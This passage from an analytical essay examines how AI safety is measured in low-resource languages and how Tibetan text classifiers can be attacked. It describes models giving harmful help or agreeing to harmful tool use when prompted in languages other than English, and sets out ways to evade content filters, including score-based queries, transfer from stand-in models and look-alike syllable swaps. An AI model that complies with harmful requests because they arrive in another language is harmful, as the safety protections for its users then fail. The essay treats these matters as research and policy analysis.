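The share of Migone's 21.9–44.4% that this effect could explain depends on how often each model fails in English. A model that gave unsafe answers to 2% of English requests would have a conditional rate of about 2% by chance, so a rate of 22% would point to a real difference between languages or a flaw in the test. The same 22% would be close to chance for a model that failed on 20% of English requests. Publishing the counts in both directions would settle the question, as it would for the Tibetan classifiers.

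Even the choice of which responses to condition on can change how models rank. Migone tried three versions of the calculation, meant to estimate the same quantity from the same responses, and nine of the ten models changed rank. These rates are therefore not a reliable way for a buyer to decide which model is safest.

The two studies also test different languages. MultiJail's low-resource languages include Bengali and Swahili, which have tens of millions of speakers or more and appear on many websites. The other study's 78 low-resource languages must include many with far less text. It's quite possible that leading models have mostly closed the gap in Bengali but not in smaller languages.

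Migone is a vice-president at Welo Data, according to a company announcement (Welo Data, 2026). The company supplies multilingual data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that they need more of it. That interest makes an independent replication more valuable, but it is no reason to dismiss the result.

### Mistranslated requests

Most of these tests use translated prompts, and a mistranslation can make a model look less safe or safer than it is. In MultiJail, one translation turned a request about hot-wiring a car into one about warming a car. Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a grader comparing the answer with the English original might mark it as unsafe. A garbled request might also lead to a confused reply that counts as safe.

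For the item-response study, native speakers rated 945 requests translated into Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66, for a total of 11% of the requests. The dataset's creators had said that native speakers translated it.

Translation quality had little effect on the overall results, explaining only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$. But bad translations were more common among the most extreme cases, where the researchers found six severe errors and would have expected about two poor translations by chance. Translation errors therefore can't explain the general pattern in those three languages, though they can easily mislead someone who looks only at the most extreme cases.

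A correct translation can still change what a request means to its readers. In 12 of 30 extreme cases with perfect translations, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to an American agency. Some requests sounded less threatening in the other language.

The English originals have problems too. A language model rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A refusal would count as safe behaviour, even though it would leave the person worse off.

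Errors are likely to be more serious in languages with poor translation software. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), a company post on what appears to be the 79-language study, describes commercial machine translation with human review and quality checks on a sample. Migone acknowledges that the language families that look riskiest also more often have broken translations, so real differences in risk can't be separated from translation faults. The differences between models in how risk varies across families remained after every control.

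The Tibetan benchmarks are better protected against this, because people who know the language corrected the machine translations.

### Unusable answers

A model that barely knows a language may produce nothing harmful because its answers are useless. *S-Eval* (2024) describes a model that often gave irrelevant or repetitive answers in Korean, which made it look safer. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to only about 80% of requests in low-resource languages, compared with nearly 100% in high-resource ones.

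*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested ten models in seven languages, including Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. In small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, most of the harmless answers that the researchers checked in lower-resource languages were unusable.

Suppose a model gets 100 harmful requests in English, refuses 90 and gives harmful help with the other 10. Given the same requests in Tibetan, it refuses 30, gives harmful help with 12 and produces nonsense for 58. The unsafe rates are close, at 10% in English and 12% in Tibetan, but the Tibetan rate rises to 29% (12 of 42) when the nonsense answers are excluded.

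The 12% measures the model's current risk. The 29% may be a better guide to the risk as its Tibetan improves, because some of the nonsense will turn into usable answers. If developers improve a model's Tibetan without also training it to refuse in Tibetan, the model could become more dangerous.

Researchers can keep these cases apart by using three labels instead of two. *Evaluating and Mitigating Linguistic Discrimination in Large Language Models* (2024) did this for four models in 74 languages, with all 8,880 responses sorted by hand into safe, harmful and invalid. This took a lot of work even with only 30 questions per language and model, and few later studies have done as much.

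It also helps to test what a model does, not just what it writes. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, models agreed to use a web tool for a harmful request an average of 46.9% of the time in English and 67.4% in the other languages. Using a tool doesn't require fluent Lao, so bad grammar can't hide this kind of failure. But the cause may still be poor comprehension, since a model might open a page without understanding that the request was harmful.

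Models can also refuse too often. A model that refused every request in Tibetan would get a perfect safety score but be useless to Tibetans. *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones and measures refusals of both. Neither Tibetan benchmark tests for excessive refusal, because both use multiple-choice questions rather than requests that a model could refuse.

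### Who grades the answers

Because they have thousands or millions of responses to grade, most studies use another language model as the grader, which may also be weaker in the language being tested. This makes small gaps between languages hard to interpret. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English and 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in five other languages (9.3%). But the researchers used a small translation model and a grader with only a billion parameters, so some of the 35 could be translation or grading errors.

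*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the drawbacks of safety training across languages, checked its grader by translating every response back into English and having the grader judge it again. The scores barely changed on average. Native speakers also rated 50 of the translated requests in each language. Back-translation works well when the translation software is good, as it was for the languages in that study, but for Tibetan it could introduce as many errors as it removes.

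The evidence on automatic grading in Tibetan is fairly encouraging. Li and colleagues compared language models' scores for answers about culture and language with those of human experts, and found a correlation of 0.77 in Tibetan. Across the three languages, over 84% of the scores were within one point of each other on a scale of 0 to 5. But these comparisons didn't include safety, and grading an answer about Tibetan festivals is different from deciding whether a badly written answer would help someone cause harm.

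## Systems in use: who could attack them and who would be harmed

Unlike changing the predicted topic of a news title in a laboratory, an attack on a working system could harm people, depending on what the system is for, who wants to fool it and what its operator does with its output. In the TSTricker study, Cao and colleagues attacked only classifiers they had trained themselves, although they mention hate speech detection and sentiment analysis on social media as uses for such models to motivate the work.

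| System | Possible attackers | People a successful attack would harm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for abuse and hate speech | Harassers | The people they target |
| Spam and fraud filter | Fraudsters | People who receive the messages |
| Sentiment and topic monitoring | People hiding from it, or faking a trend | Anyone who relies on the figures |
| Political censorship | Writers whose posts the censor would delete | Few people, unless the post incites violence |

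The motives in the table are inferred, not taken from reports of attacks. The Tibetan experiments come closest to the third row because TU_SA is a sentiment task, but none of them used abusive posts, spam or censored text.

### Failures on record

One of the best-known moderation failures in a low-resource language happened in Myanmar. In 2018 Facebook acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence there. The year before, the army had driven hundreds of thousands of Rohingya Muslims out of the country. Facebook had few reviewers who could read Burmese. In addition, most people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a local encoding that is incompatible with Unicode, so the same word could reach Facebook's software as two different sequences of codes. Facebook's engineers later said this made it harder to detect harmful posts automatically.

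Text in Zawgyi affects a classifier much as a deliberate encoding trick would. But people wrote in Zawgyi because their phones stored Burmese that way, not because they were trying to fool anyone.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank founded by the Australian government, studied online censorship in China. According to its report *The Party's AI* (2025), the large language models behind the censorship tools work in Chinese and can't filter what millions of people post in minority languages. Companies partly make up for this with human reviewers, and some companies advertise for people who read Tibetan or Uyghur. This evidence concerns what the software can do and doesn't show how many posts it missed.

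The third example concerns chatbots. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, a prize-winning student essay published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, report that the models tested would still write hate speech when asked in languages like Kazakh and Mongolian. A platform's filter might still catch the text when somebody posted it, because detecting hate speech is a separate task from refusing to write it.

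These systems were weak even on ordinary writing and failed without adversarial text, so a harasser would have had little reason to disguise abusive messages.

### What an outside attacker can see

The Tibetan attacks need the classifier's probabilities and may take over 800 queries for one news title, but someone who posts on a platform sees only whether the post stays up.

A score-based attack can't search for the best replacements without the model's probabilities. Suppose a filter gives a post a 95% probability of being abusive and deletes everything above 50%. If one replacement lowered the probability to 90% and another to 60%, a score-based attack would keep the second and build on it. A user who saw only that both versions were deleted couldn't tell which was better. Label-only attacks can work without probabilities, often by starting from a heavily altered text that passes the filter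 and moving it back towards the original, but they usually need many queries too.

An attacker on a platform has to submit each query as a post. At 50 posts a day, 833 queries would take 17 days, and the platform might close the account before then. ASPI describes a Tencent moderation system that gives users risk scores and increases the penalties for repeated violations.

Even the label can be unreliable. Platforms sometimes leave a post up but show it to very few people (shadow banning), so an attacker may mistake a failure for a success. Human reviewers may also delete a post that the software let through.

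Fraudsters can test a filter more easily, because they can send messages to their own accounts and see which ones arrive. However, spam filters can also check links and the sender's behaviour, which respelling a syllable doesn't change. The message also has to stay readable enough for the victim to act on it.

Some insiders could see more of a moderation system's output than users do. Baidu sells its moderation tools to other companies, and ASPI reports that the tools use probability thresholds to decide whether to block a post, slow its spread or queue it for review. If a client can see those probabilities, its employees could run a score-based attack without posting anything. For now, this matters more for Chinese than for Tibetan because the underlying models are Chinese-language models.

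### Transfer and ordinary respelling

An attacker can avoid most of these limits by training a public model to do roughly the same job as the filter, attacking it offline with as many queries as they like, and posting only the altered texts. This works if the texts transfer, meaning they also fool the real filter.

Nobody has published CINO's scores on the original texts behind AdvTS for comparison, so it is unknown how well Tibetan attacks transfer between models. The Polish experiments give better evidence of transfer, since edits chosen with a small stand-in classifier also fooled much larger models.

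A low transfer rate could still be enough, because an attacker can try several versions. If each had a 20% chance of getting through, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%$$

The real figure would probably be lower, because versions made with the same stand-in are likely to fail together. The failed attempts would also count against the account.

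The stand-in also needs suitable training labels. An attacker imitating a hate speech filter would need Tibetan posts labelled as abusive or harmless, and one imitating a censor would have to guess the censor's unpublished rules.

Most people who evade filters probably don't use a model. They respell a word, and if the post survives, others copy the spelling. In effect, they are running a label-only attack together. A platform can notice 833 attempts more easily when they come from one account than when 833 people make one each. ASPI mentions the "inventive evasion tactics used by netizens" in China, and it collected job advertisements for reviewers who would report new slang and coded political references so that engineers could update the software.

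Tibetan users could evade a classifier without special tools by swapping in syllables that look alike, which anyone who reads the language can think of. They could also post a picture of the text or a voice message, which a text-only classifier can't process. Someone trying to evade a classifier is therefore much more likely to use one of these methods than to run TSCheater.

Misspellings can also hurt people who aren't evading anything. If a typing error pushes a harmless post over the threshold, the platform deletes it, and the writer may never find out why. ASPI reports that users in China have no formal way to appeal removals.

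### Monitoring opinion in Tibetan

ASPI notes that companies have little commercial reason to build language models for Tibetan. The Chinese state, however, has been paying for them. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory for "ethnic language intelligent analysis and security governance" at Minzu University of China. It develops models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, and one of its main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion. The lab's website describes the goal as a "prevention and control" platform that would combine monitoring, early warning and decision-making. A second centre at the university has received state funding to detect and track online topics across Tibetan and Chinese.

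In the TSCheater paper, Cao and colleagues list what appears to be the second centre as an affiliation, although the English names differ slightly. That doesn't show that anyone uses the attack research for monitoring. The stated purpose of the attack papers is to test and defend models.

Most of ASPI's evidence on these projects comes from official websites and funding records, which are better evidence of what the institutions intend than of what they have built. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch published a notice seeking a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto Huawei servers. The notice is the closest thing to evidence of a working Tibetan model, but it doesn't establish that the model is used to monitor anyone.

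If such monitoring uses classifiers like the ones in the attack studies, ordinary mistakes could do more harm than any attack. Suppose 10,000 of 100,000 posts criticise a policy, and the classifier labels 75% of each kind correctly, about CINO's accuracy on TU_SA. It would flag 7,500 critical posts and 22,500 others. Three quarters of the flags would be wrong, and the operator would think that 30% of posts are critical when only 10% are.

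A few dozen people respelling their posts would hardly change that estimate. But if officials act on individual flags, most of the people they investigate will not have criticised anything.

### The Ethnic Unity Law

China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress, which also contains the rule on the prominence of Mandarin, took effect on July 1, 2026, and gives platforms another reason to check minority-language posts. Article 31 forbids making or spreading content that undermines ethnic unity, and gives ethnic hatred and discrimination as examples. Network operators that find such content must immediately stop transmitting it, remove it, keep a record and report it to the authorities.

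Wei's (2026) comparison of the drafts, in *Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress*, shows that this duty became more specific. The first draft, in September 2025, required operators to deal with such content immediately and keep it from spreading. The December draft also required them to stop transmitting it and delete it.

Much of this isn't new. Lopez and Ottinger note that inciting ethnic hatred online has been illegal since 2017, and that platforms have had to police content that "undermines ethnic unity" since March 2020. The anthropologist Gerald Roche, who has studied language politics in China for decades, similarly considers the law mostly a codification of existing practice (Domino Theory, *Anthropologist Gerald Roche on China’s New Ethnic Unity Law*).

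Article 31 mentions AI as a technology for exchange activities, in a sentence that also encourages companies to spread content about national unity. The duty to remove posts doesn't specify any technology. Lopez and Ottinger argue that a law this broad needs enforcement on a scale that only AI can realistically provide, and they cite Article 52, which calls for early warning of "major risks" in ethnic affairs. Their argument is plausible for the country as a whole but less certain for Tibetan, because China has only about six million Tibetans and not all of them write the language. A platform might manage Tibetan posts with keyword lists and a few reviewers.

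The essay's main conclusion is that AI is worse at policing in minority languages than people assume, and that the law already requires more than the technology can fully do. Lopez and Ottinger think the state has made progress in building minority-language data, but that this progress hasn't reached the commercial models people use. ASPI had reported the same a year earlier. This limit may not last, since the best general models already read Tibetan much better than those of early 2025 did.

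Critics object to the law for reasons that have little to do with AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *China ethnic unity law comes into force* (2026) quotes Amnesty International, which expects the law to "further institutionalize policies of forced assimilation". Eight United Nations human rights experts wrote to Beijing in April 2026, and none of the concerns in their letter mentioned AI, according to Lopez and Ottinger.

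The law also gives the government a legal basis for prosecuting people outside China whose actions harm "ethnic unity", according to Manila Bulletin's *China adopts an ethnic unity law that critics say will cement assimilation* (2026). Wang (2026) responds in *China’s ethnic unity law aims to rejuvenate and defend, not repress* that this clause covers only acts that endanger national security.

The dispute matters to Tibetans in India and Nepal. ASPI reports that the laboratory at Minzu University also plans to analyse online opinion in countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, which includes Nepal.

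### Who gains from a more robust classifier

In the first Tibetan attack study, Cao and colleagues warn that fragile models could lead to "political security problems" and threaten the stable development of minority areas. As Chinese officials use the term, political security includes protecting the Communist Party's rule. People who accept the government's account of its policies will see a robust Tibetan classifier as protection against incitement, while critics will see it as a better tool of control.

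Article 31 supports both of them because it puts two kinds of content into one category. A post that calls for attacks on Tibetans is ethnic hatred, and Tibetans would benefit from a filter that catches it however the writer spells it. A post that asks for more schooling in Tibetan might fall into the same category, as undermining unity. ASPI lists "advocacy for cultural autonomy" among the topics that reviewers may look for in Tibetan and Uyghur posts. If annotators give both posts the same label, adversarial training will make both harder to disguise.

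Robustness could also reduce wrongful removals, since a classifier that has learned to ignore typing errors should delete fewer harmless posts that contain them. A critic could fairly answer that accurate censorship would take away some of the room to speak that inaccurate censorship leaves.

But a weak classifier doesn't reliably protect anyone. A company that can't check Tibetan posts automatically may block more keywords, hire more reviewers or stop accepting posts in Tibetan. Refusing all Tibetan posts would silence far more people than a working classifier would.

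Researchers who build a Tibetan hate speech filter can make it less useful for censorship by labelling threats and abuse separately from political opinions, and by publishing the instructions they gave their annotators. Outsiders could then check whether the filter also flags political posts. An operator could still retrain the filter, but would have to collect its own labels.

### Publishing the attack code

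Cao and colleagues released code that lets other researchers rerun the attacks, which helps considerably in a field with so few research groups.

The code is less useful for getting past a real filter. It needs probabilities that platforms don't show, and the published victim models perform different tasks from a hate speech filter or a censor. Swapping in look-alike syllables is the easiest part to reuse, but people who read Tibetan can do that without software. Withholding the code would also have achieved little, because the papers describe the methods in enough detail for a competent programmer to rebuild them.

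Developers of filters have more to gain from the code than attackers do. They can see their own model's probabilities, so they could easily adapt the code, generate altered posts and train on the ones that readers accept. Both a team protecting Tibetans from abuse and a state monitoring laboratory could do this. People concerned about surveillance therefore have more reason to worry about the code's defensive uses than about attacks.

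Publishing these attacks seems reasonable, since the researchers tested them only on research models. An attack that worked on a live filter would be a harder case. Security researchers normally warn a product's owner before they publish a flaw, so that the owner can fix it. A warning about an abuse filter protects the people the filter serves, but a warning about a censorship system would help the censor close a gap that people may be relying on, so researchers would have to decide whether to give it.
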